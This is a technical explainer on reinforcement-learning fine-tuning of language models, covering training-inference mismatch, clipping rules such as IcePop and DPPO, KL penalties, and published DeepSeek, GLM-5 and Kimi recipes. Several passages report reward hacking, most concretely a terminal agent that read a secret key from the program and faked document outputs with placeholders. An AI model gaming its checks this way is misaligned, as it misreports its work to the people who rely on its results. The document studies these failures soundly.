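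These limits had a real effect in *DAPO*, which made 16 updates per batch rather than one.

### Why sampling and training probabilities differ

Running several updates on one batch makes its responses stale, because each update moves the policy further from the version that generated them. But token probabilities can differ between sampling and training even before the first update. Most projects generate responses with fast inference software, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs load the same weights but round numbers and order their sums differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

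Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how its effect depends on the token. Let $p$ be the training software's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the inference software's. Their ratio is

$$k=\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\epsilon},$$

where ε is the difference between the two log-odds. If the training software's odds are twice the inference software's, a token with $p=0.02$ has a ratio of 1.98, while one with $p=0.98$ has a ratio of only 1.02. In their measurements, ε was almost unrelated to how confident the model was. Large ratios therefore come mostly from unlikely tokens, even when the software disagrees equally about likely ones.

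The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, which affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues found that ε stayed close to zero in an ordinary model but was occasionally very large in a mixture-of-experts model. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies inconsistent expert selection as the main source of instability in such models. Lower precision adds to the problem. According to LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), the discrepancy grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model when training uses 16-bit numbers and generation uses 8-bit ones.

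Some projects reduce the mismatch by addressing its cause. DeepSeek records the experts selected during generation and uses the same ones in training, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes as crucial for stability. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a similar problem in the part of the model that selects which 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. When that selection could vary between identical runs, performance fell drastically within a few training steps, and switching to a slightly slower but deterministic selection fixed the problem.

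Long episodes of tool use make both staleness and mismatch worse. Small differences accumulate over the tokens. If each token's log-ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ratio for a whole response would typically be off by a factor of 2 after 5,000 tokens and by a factor of 13 after 65,536, the limit that Ivison and colleagues set for their terminal agents. Episodes also take very different amounts of time. To avoid leaving GPUs idle, the *GLM-5* team let generation continue while training updated the weights, so one episode could contain tokens from several versions of the model. The team recorded those versions and discarded an episode if the oldest version was too far out of date.

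Wang (2026) argues that long episodes make it essential to fix the mismatch at its source. But fixing expert selection does not correct for stale responses, so developers also need rules for handling the remaining drift.

### Discarding tokens and responses

In principle, a trainer can correct the mismatch exactly by multiplying each token's update by $k$. This gives less weight to tokens that the inference software samples too often and more to those it samples too rarely. But a few very large values of $k$ can dominate a batch. Yu and colleagues calculated that, for one trained mixture-of-experts model, exact correction made their bound on gradient noise more than twenty times as large as it was with no correction.

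*Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on Inclusion AI's trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, introduced a rule called IcePop that discards tokens with extreme ratios. It multiplies the update by

$$M(k)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } a\le k\le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ring-1T set limits of 0.5 and 5 on the ratio of a token's probability in the training software to its probability in the inference software, and *GLM-5* narrowed them to 0.5 and 2. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the inference software gives it 0.10, the ratio is 3, so Ring-1T triples the token's update and *GLM-5* drops the token. Both also use PPO's clipping, which depends on how far the updates have moved the training software's own probabilities.

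Such tokens are discarded early because the mismatch can make itself worse. *Every Step Evolves* proves that, under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the two programs' distributions grows by at least a constant factor at each training step. If that factor were 1.01, the divergence would be about 20 times as large after 300 steps. A run could therefore seem to be training normally for a long time before it collapsed.

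Yu and colleagues' formula shows why fixed limits on the ratio still mainly affect unlikely tokens. They instead cap $k$ at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.98 for a token with $p=0.02$ and 1.02 for one with $p=0.98$. On three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave a higher average score over five mathematics benchmarks than IcePop and the other corrections they tested. When they let the cap become narrower than the rounding error of the stored probabilities, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

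*DeepSeek-V3.2* applies its rule to whole responses. It removes a response from the clipped part of the GRPO objective if the response has a negative advantage and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\tau,$$

where τ is a threshold. The left side estimates the KL divergence per token from the sampling policy to the current one. DeepSeek takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ directly from the inference software, so the estimate includes both staleness and mismatch.

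The average log ratio of sampling probability to current probability across tokens detects broad drift better than isolated changes. If the current policy gives every token of a 1,000-token response 95% of its sampling probability, the average is 0.051. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0005 and the rest stay the same, the average is only 0.007.

DeepSeek's rule never removes responses with a positive advantage, however far the policy has drifted. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. DeepSeek also reports that the rule stabilized some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but does not quantify the benefit. The KL penalty still applies to responses that the rule removes from the rest of the objective, so DeepSeek evidently did not treat the rule and the penalty as substitutes.

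*GLM-5* simplifies IcePop for agent training. When the weights change during an episode, recovering the exact sampling policy would require a long history of saved models. *GLM-5* instead divides the current policy's probability for each token by the one the inference software recorded, and drops every token whose ratio falls outside a set range. PPO's clipping would keep some of these tokens. If the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, PPO still allows an update that raises it, while the *GLM-5* rule can drop the token. This rule introduces some bias but avoids tracking old models, and the paper reports more stable training.

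### Ratios and probability shifts

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10, far outside any usual clipping range, but only 0.0009 of the probability has moved. Yet a limit of 0.2 allows a drop from 0.9 to 0.75, which moves 0.15 of the probability, because the ratio is 0.83.

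The theory behind PPO limits the change in the whole distribution, which total variation distance can measure:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a)-\pi_\theta(a)\big|=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|\rho(a)-1|\big].$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible next tokens and ρ is PPO's ratio. Clipping checks $|\rho-1|$ only for the sampled token, and that single value is a very noisy estimate of the average.

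Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) blocks an update only if the token distribution is already more than a threshold distance from the sampling policy's and the update would push the sampled token's probability further in the direction it has moved. Computing the full distance takes too much memory, so DPPO treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single outcome. The distance then reduces to $|\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)-\pi_\theta(y_t)|$, the change in the sampled token's probability. Another version uses the KL divergence between the same two-outcome distributions. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens separately gave similar results.

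The table shows which limits four changes would exceed. It uses *DAPO*'s clipping range, the shift threshold of 0.1 that Ivison and colleagues chose, and the thresholds of 0.2 for the shift and 0.05 for KL that Qi and colleagues used in most of their large runs:

| Change | Ratio | Shift | Exceeds clipping range | Exceeds shift of 0.1 | Exceeds shift of 0.2 | Exceeds KL of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
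| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.9 to 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.05 to 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0495 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The third row is Qi and colleagues' example of a dangerous change that clipping misses, but their threshold of 0.2 misses it too. When a probability falls, a shift limit of 0.2 is never stricter than ordinary clipping, because a 20% fall lowers the probability by at most 0.2. Any advantage of this version over clipping must therefore come mostly from giving rare tokens more freedom.

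A separate experiment supports that explanation. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with *DAPO*'s clipping range but removed both limits for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster, and this worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell, much as the *DAPO* researchers had feared.

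### What makes training collapse

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually train it to solve nearly all of them. They made four updates per batch at 16-bit precision, which exposes numerical problems. Two methods with no limit on drift collapsed as the mismatch grew, while DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached almost perfect training rewards.

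The collapse also depended on which probabilities the limit used. Many training libraries recompute the sampling probabilities with the training software before applying the clipping range. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.9, and the training software gives it 0.3 with the same weights. The recomputed ratio starts at 1, so clipping doesn't account for the gap of 0.6. A method that clipped this way collapsed, as did the KL version of DPPO when Qi and colleagues made the same change to it. The *GLM-5* team's decision to use recorded probabilities for agents is consistent with this result.

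Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates on responses with a negative advantage when a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a very small share of updates caused the failure. They suggest that strongly punishing tokens the model considers likely damages what it already knows. DeepSeek also singled out responses with a negative advantage, although a few such tokens would barely affect its average over the whole response.

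Qi and colleagues conclude that a limit on each step is essential even at very low learning rates. Hu and colleagues trained stably with one update per batch and no active clipping, so this conclusion is too general. It better fits training with several updates per batch or a large mismatch.

The larger DPPO experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five setups, four of them based on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025. GRPO collapsed in one setup, and CISPO, which keeps every token's update, collapsed in another. DPPO without matched expert selection beat both GRPO and CISPO with it, which weakens Wang's case that matched selection is indispensable. Adding matched selection improved DPPO further. These results are training curves, so the size of DPPO's advantage is hard to judge.

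Tighter limits do not always make training more stable. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that, in a mixture-of-experts model, the mismatch grew faster when individual tokens were clipped more strongly, but not when whole responses were clipped. Qi and colleagues found that capping the correction ratio at 3 made their unstable methods collapse sooner. Yu and colleagues, however, improved accuracy with a cap that depended on the token's probability.

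Formal guarantees offer little help in choosing a limit. Qi and colleagues prove that the gain in expected reward is at least an estimate from the sampled responses minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward, $T$ is the maximum response length and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any token. With a reward of at most 1, responses of 5,000 tokens and a distance of 0.15, this comes to about 1.1 million. A second bound uses the distances summed over a response, but to keep its error below 1, the average distance per token would have to stay under 0.00005. The case for the thresholds in use is therefore empirical.

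### Many small steps

These limits reset with each batch, because the latest model becomes the new sampling policy. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so after seven batches with a limit of 0.15 each (1.05 in total), the next-token distribution could be anything. With *DAPO*'s upper limit, a token's probability can grow by up to a factor of $1.28^n$ over $n$ batches.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts the single token "{" as an answer, and the model initially gives that token a probability of one in a million. A clipping limit of 0.28 would let the probability pass 50% after 54 batches, and a shift limit of 0.15 would let it do so after four. Actual changes are usually much smaller, because learning rates are low and the model has to sample the token first. But neither limit reduces the incentive to move further toward this hack. A KL penalty strong enough to deter the hack, such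 as the one with a β of 0.1 in the earlier example, keeps deterring it however long training continues.

The policy can drift past these limits even within a batch. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO's rule acts only once the policy has moved outside the allowed region. The rule then removes a token's update but does not pull the policy back, and updates to other tokens can still change the blocked token's probability because they share the same weights.

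Limiting each step slows drift, and a short run may end before the model has moved far. A well-chosen limit can also make training more stable, as Ivison and colleagues found when they compared DPPO with GRPO in early pilot experiments. But these limits cannot correct a wrong reward, because they apply equally to steps toward a reward hack and steps toward a correct answer.

In their own experiment with a learned reward, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPPO on open-ended requests. The reward model's score rose from 51.32 at step 150 to 70.27 at step 450, but later checkpoints did worse than the one from step 150 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of open-ended answers. Qi and colleagues interpreted this as reward hacking, and it occurred even though DPPO limited drift from the sampling policy throughout. GRPO's reward rose more slowly, reaching 45.24 at step 450, so a limit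 that makes training more efficient may also let a model exploit a flawed reward sooner.

Ivison and colleagues trained their terminal agents with DPPO and β = 0. A language model that reviewed their original 14,601 tasks judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution. Another pass repaired most of the flawed tasks and dropped the rest. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite when trained on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% when trained on the original set.

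A brief check of the final model's benchmark attempts still found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it imported the key from the program instead. It called this cheating in its reasoning before it submitted the answer. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholders with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The cases show that the model sometimes cheated after training with a limit on every step, but not that training caused the cheating, because Ivison and colleagues did not report the same check for the starting model.

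## What published training recipes did from 2024 to 2026

After 2024, developers of large open-weight models took different approaches to the KL penalty. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty, Zhipu AI dropped it, and Moonshot AI penalized drift from the sampling policy instead of a fixed reference. Companies that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish too little about their training for a comparison.

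### DeepSeek

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives many training details that the first version omitted. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore measured drift from 26 successive reference policies.

The NVIDIA researchers also reset their reference policy, but did so when validation scores fell or stalled. Under the idealized calculation for such resets, DeepSeek's 26 rounds at β = 0.001 are equivalent to one round at about 0.00004. Real training does not reach the optimum in every round, but the original base model probably had little influence by the end. Projects that set β to zero therefore removed a constraint that DeepSeek had already made very weak.

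For R1, DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. The lower limit on the probability ratio is then 1 − 10 = −9, which has no effect because the ratio cannot be negative. The upper limit is 11. For a single token, that allows the probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one batch. But the paper's formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, and a 5,000-token response reaches a ratio of 11 once its tokens are 0.05% likelier on average. How loose the upper limit was therefore depends on whether the code followed the formula. DeepSeek reports that a lower ε hurt performance by cutting off the gradients of many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

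R1's second stage of reinforcement learning added learned rewards. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model on 106,000 labelled prompts. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek kept the penalty for its later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and corrected the KL estimator. It reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in some domains, such as mathematics. It gives no scores or explanation for this. The reason could be that mathematics has accurate answer checkers, or that its long responses accumulate more KL divergence.

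DeepSeek-V3.2 combined training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that can occur when stages run in sequence. If DeepSeek varied the KL coefficient β by prompt within that stage, a stronger penalty on chat prompts could have preserved the model's chat behaviour while mathematics training changed the same weights. A penalty on mathematics prompts alone would not protect chat in this way.

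The two models' KL coefficients are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages of a right and a wrong answer therefore differ by 1, compared with at least 2 in standard GRPO, so the same β is at least twice as strong relative to the reward.

### Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI

Zhipu AI built the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* on GRPO and IcePop, the rule from Ring-1T that discards tokens with a large training-inference mismatch. The original IcePop objective included a KL penalty, which Zhipu AI removed "to accelerate RL improvement." Its report doesn't measure the gain. The formula still contains a β, set to 2, but this is the limit on the mismatch ratio, not a KL coefficient.

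The GLM-5 team describes this stage as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, PPO's clipping had no effect, as in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. IcePop limited the disagreement between the training and inference programs, but nothing in the objective limited total drift from the starting model. The rewards for mathematics, science, code and tool use were all 0 or 1, but they came from a mixture of judge models and evaluation systems, so not all of them were exact checks.

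In Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 post-training course, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 appear as recipes with no KL penalty and no reference policy. This is true of a fixed reference policy, but Moonshot AI has long penalized drift from the sampling policy. For Kimi k1.5, released in January 2025, it used the current model as the reference in each round of training, then replaced it and reset the optimizer. Kimi K2 minimizes

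$$\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the responses to the same prompt and τ sets the strength of the restraint. The expression reaches zero when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}.$$

This is approximately the optimal KL-penalized policy, with the sampling policy as the reference and τ in place of β. For example, if half the responses to a prompt are correct, a correct one has a reward 0.5 above average. At τ = 0.1, training would stop raising its probability once it had grown by a factor of about 148. In the next round, the new model becomes the sampling policy and the limit is measured from there, so it slows drift but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point.

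Kimi K2.5 replaced this with a per-token term, $\tau\,(\log\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})^2$, and ignored tokens whose log-ratio fell outside a set interval. The squared log-ratio is twice the $k_2$ estimator of KL divergence, so the term acts much like a KL penalty of strength $2\tau$ toward the sampling policy.

Moonshot AI published *Kimi K3*, its report on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. Long agent tasks can pause and resume in a later training round, so some of their tokens come from older versions of the model, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* on the technical blog codepointer. Moonshot uses a per-token restraint to handle this.

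### The recipes side by side

The table includes several projects from earlier sections. "Verifiers" covers answer checkers and tests. The penalty column covers only penalties for drift from a reference policy, not from the sampling policy.

| Year | Project | Reward | KL penalty | Stated reason for removal | Other restraints or aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* | Learned reward model | β = 0.04 | Kept | One update per batch |
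| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiers, then also preference models | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | Kept | Very wide clipping range |
| 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Verifiers, including a trained judge | Toward the latest model only | – | Optimizer reset each round |
| 2025 | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Verifiers | None | Slower learning, cost, complexity | Low learning rate |
| 2025 | *DAPO* | Verifiers | None | Long reasoning requires drift | Clipping with a higher upper limit |
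| 2025 | Dr. GRPO | Verifiers | None | Accurate reward, cost | Clipping |
| 2025 | Skywork-OR1 | Verifiers | None | Scores stopped improving | Adaptive entropy bonus |
| 2025 | *Scaling Up RL* | Mostly verifiers | β = 0.0001, with resets | Kept | Higher upper clipping limit |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Verifiers and rubrics | Varies by domain | Weak or none can help in mathematics | Removal of stale responses, matched experts |
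| 2025–26 | Kimi K2 to K3 | Verifiers and rubrics | None toward a fixed reference | – | Penalty on drift from the sampling policy |
| 2026 | GLM-5, reasoning stage | Verifiers and judge models | None | Faster improvement | IcePop |
| 2026 | *TMAX* | Tests | None | Lower reward with a penalty | DPPO |

Of the recipes not in the table, MiMo dropped the KL penalty and Light-R1 kept it. Smaller projects still use it. For example, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (September 2026) trains a model on formally checked logical reasoning with a $k_3$ KL loss against a fixed reference policy.

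In October, *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 and limited the KL term for each token to between −10 and 10. If that term is $k_3$, it reaches 10 when a token has become about 13.6 times less likely than under the reference policy. Beyond that point the limited term is constant, so it has no gradient and no longer restrains the model where it has drifted furthest. The limit does prevent the huge updates that worried DeepSeek, because the strongest push on a token that has become rarer is about 0.013, while advantages are typically around 1.

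These examples also show that a published formula is weak evidence of how a model was trained. Lambert's statement that Kimi has no KL penalty could suggest that nothing in its loss limits drift, and GLM-5's β could look like a KL coefficient. DeepSeek-V3.2's objective includes a KL penalty, but DeepSeek says it can be zero in some domains. An omitted term is even harder to interpret, because a report may simplify its formula or leave out settings that seemed unimportant. The table is also a small, uneven sample, mostly of Chinese laboratories and projects that chose to publish their methods.

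### Do developers trust verifiers more than reward models?

DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of β = 0.04 with a learned reward model in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 with verifiers in R1-Zero. This is consistent with developers dropping the penalty because they trusted verifiers more than learned rewards. But the base model and response length also changed between the two projects, so the difference in reward may not explain the lower coefficient.

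R1's second stage is a better test because it used the same model and mostly the same settings as the first stage. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. When it added preference models in the second stage, the main change in settings it names is a lower sampling temperature. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used these rewards for fewer steps, and it does not mention a stronger KL penalty.

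Limiting the number of training steps was a reasonable substitute for the KL penalty, since Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. A step limit controls the model's distance from its starting point less precisely, because the same number of steps can move a model by different amounts, but it needs no reference policy.

Moonshot AI used the same objective for verifiable and subjective tasks in Kimi K2. On subjective tasks, the model compared pairs of its own responses against rubrics (lists of written criteria), some of which targeted reward hacking. Moonshot kept updating the model's judging side with results from verifiable tasks so that its judgment could improve along with the policy. For K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit.

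When training GLM-5 on general tasks, Zhipu AI responded to the same problem by combining rewards from fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write an assessment. It considered the scoring models more vulnerable to hacking and the language-model judges more robust but noisier. It also used human-written answers as examples of good style, because training on model-written answers tended to produce verbose, formulaic text.

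These choices support the explanation's first claim, that developers trusted verifiers more, but not its second, that this trust determined the strength of the penalty. The only possible exception is DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek may have used a stronger penalty on its rubric-scored tasks, but its remark about domains does not specify which ones benefited from a stronger penalty.

The distinction between verifiers and reward models is also less clear than the explanation requires. For mathematics, Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a judge that reasons about whether an answer matches the correct one. In manual checks, the judge was right about 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a model that gives a score directly. Even with the correct answer, the judge is still a learned model, and Huang and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit this kind of judge.

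Developers also don't assume that programs that check responses are safe from cheating. In Kimi K2's instruction training, an extra check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. According to codepointer, K3's training penalized known ways of cheating on tasks that reward fast GPU code, such as storing earlier inputs or reducing numerical precision, and gave no reward for web projects that faked the result. The audit by Ivison and colleagues found the answers to 10.9% of their terminal tasks in the files the agent started with, in addition to the weak verifiers.

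### Did caution move to other restraints?

Lambert argues that developers of early reasoning models dropped the KL penalty to improve learning, and that large-scale tool use then made regularization important again. The newer regularization methods limit drift from the sampling policy, which had become the main cause of instability.

The dates support his account of the later recipes but not the idea that these restraints replaced the penalty from the start. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* had neither a penalty nor active clipping. *DAPO* dropped the penalty and raised its upper clipping limit in the same recipe, loosening two restraints at once. Rules such as IcePop appeared months later, in response to numerical problems that the KL penalty was never designed to solve. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses several of the new restraints together with a KL penalty, which also suggests that the restraints and the penalty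 serve different purposes.

During generation, developers often exclude very unlikely tokens, but the training software normally assigns a probability to every token. DeepSeek recorded which tokens it excluded during generation and excluded the same ones during training. It reports that this helped the model keep to one language, which a KL penalty could also help with.

Forgetting provides a closer substitute. GLM-5 went through separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, and each could damage skills from the one before. The developers therefore ended with distillation, in which one model learns to match others, called teachers. The teachers were checkpoints from earlier stages. GLM-5 generated its own responses to prompts from a teacher's training set, and each token had the advantage

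$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.25, the advantage is ln 2, or 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The average advantage over tokens that the current model samples equals the negative of the KL divergence from the model to the teacher. Zhipu AI had removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage, but in the final stage it minimized the same kind of divergence with no task reward.

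The reference policy changed from a model that had not yet learned the task to a teacher that had finished training on it. The pull toward the reference can oppose the reward under a conventional penalty, but here it helps the final model acquire or recover the skill. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI extended this approach to nine teachers, covering general, agent and coding tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model using a clipped version of the same log-ratio.

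This method can recover a teacher's skills, but it can also pass on the teacher's faults. If a reasoning checkpoint has learned to exploit its verifier, distillation rewards the final model for copying the exploit. The original reference policy is a better safeguard in that case because it predates the reinforcement learning that produced the exploit.

Kimi K2's training also included an older protection against forgetting, an extra loss on selected high-quality examples during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into the training of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, for a similar reason. Lambert describes most such additions as scaffolding that developers later remove, but this one reappeared in Kimi K2, which was trained without a fixed reference policy.

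### Did speed, cost and defaults decide it?

Six projects in the table removed the penalty and explained why, and their reasons mostly concern performance. Two mentioned cost, and only Dr. GRPO's developers cited the accuracy of the verifier. Developers may have left out assumptions that seemed too obvious to mention, including trust in an answer checker. Still, developers who choose settings by benchmark scores will tend to drop a penalty whose benefits those benchmarks do not measure.

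Library defaults probably influenced smaller projects more than large laboratories. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 with its own framework, slime, and Moonshot AI wrote its own objective, so neither simply accepted a setting from Hugging Face's TRL. TRL now sets the KL coefficient to zero by default. Version 0.11.4 still included an adaptive controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used to keep the KL divergence near a target, but a later rewrite removed it.

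According to Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI's library, open-instruct, applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss by default, 50 times DeepSeek-R1's coefficient. Ivison and colleagues used open-instruct for their terminal agents but chose β = 0 after comparing it with a small penalty. TRL's default is also β = 0, so its users can train without the penalty without having made that comparison.

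Lambert also presents an open-instruct run that trained the base model OLMo-2-7B without a KL penalty (β = 0) for about a million responses. The KL divergence from the reference policy, which the library still recorded, rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. Developers can therefore drop the penalty and still measure drift, but measuring it continuously requires running the reference model's forward pass throughout training.
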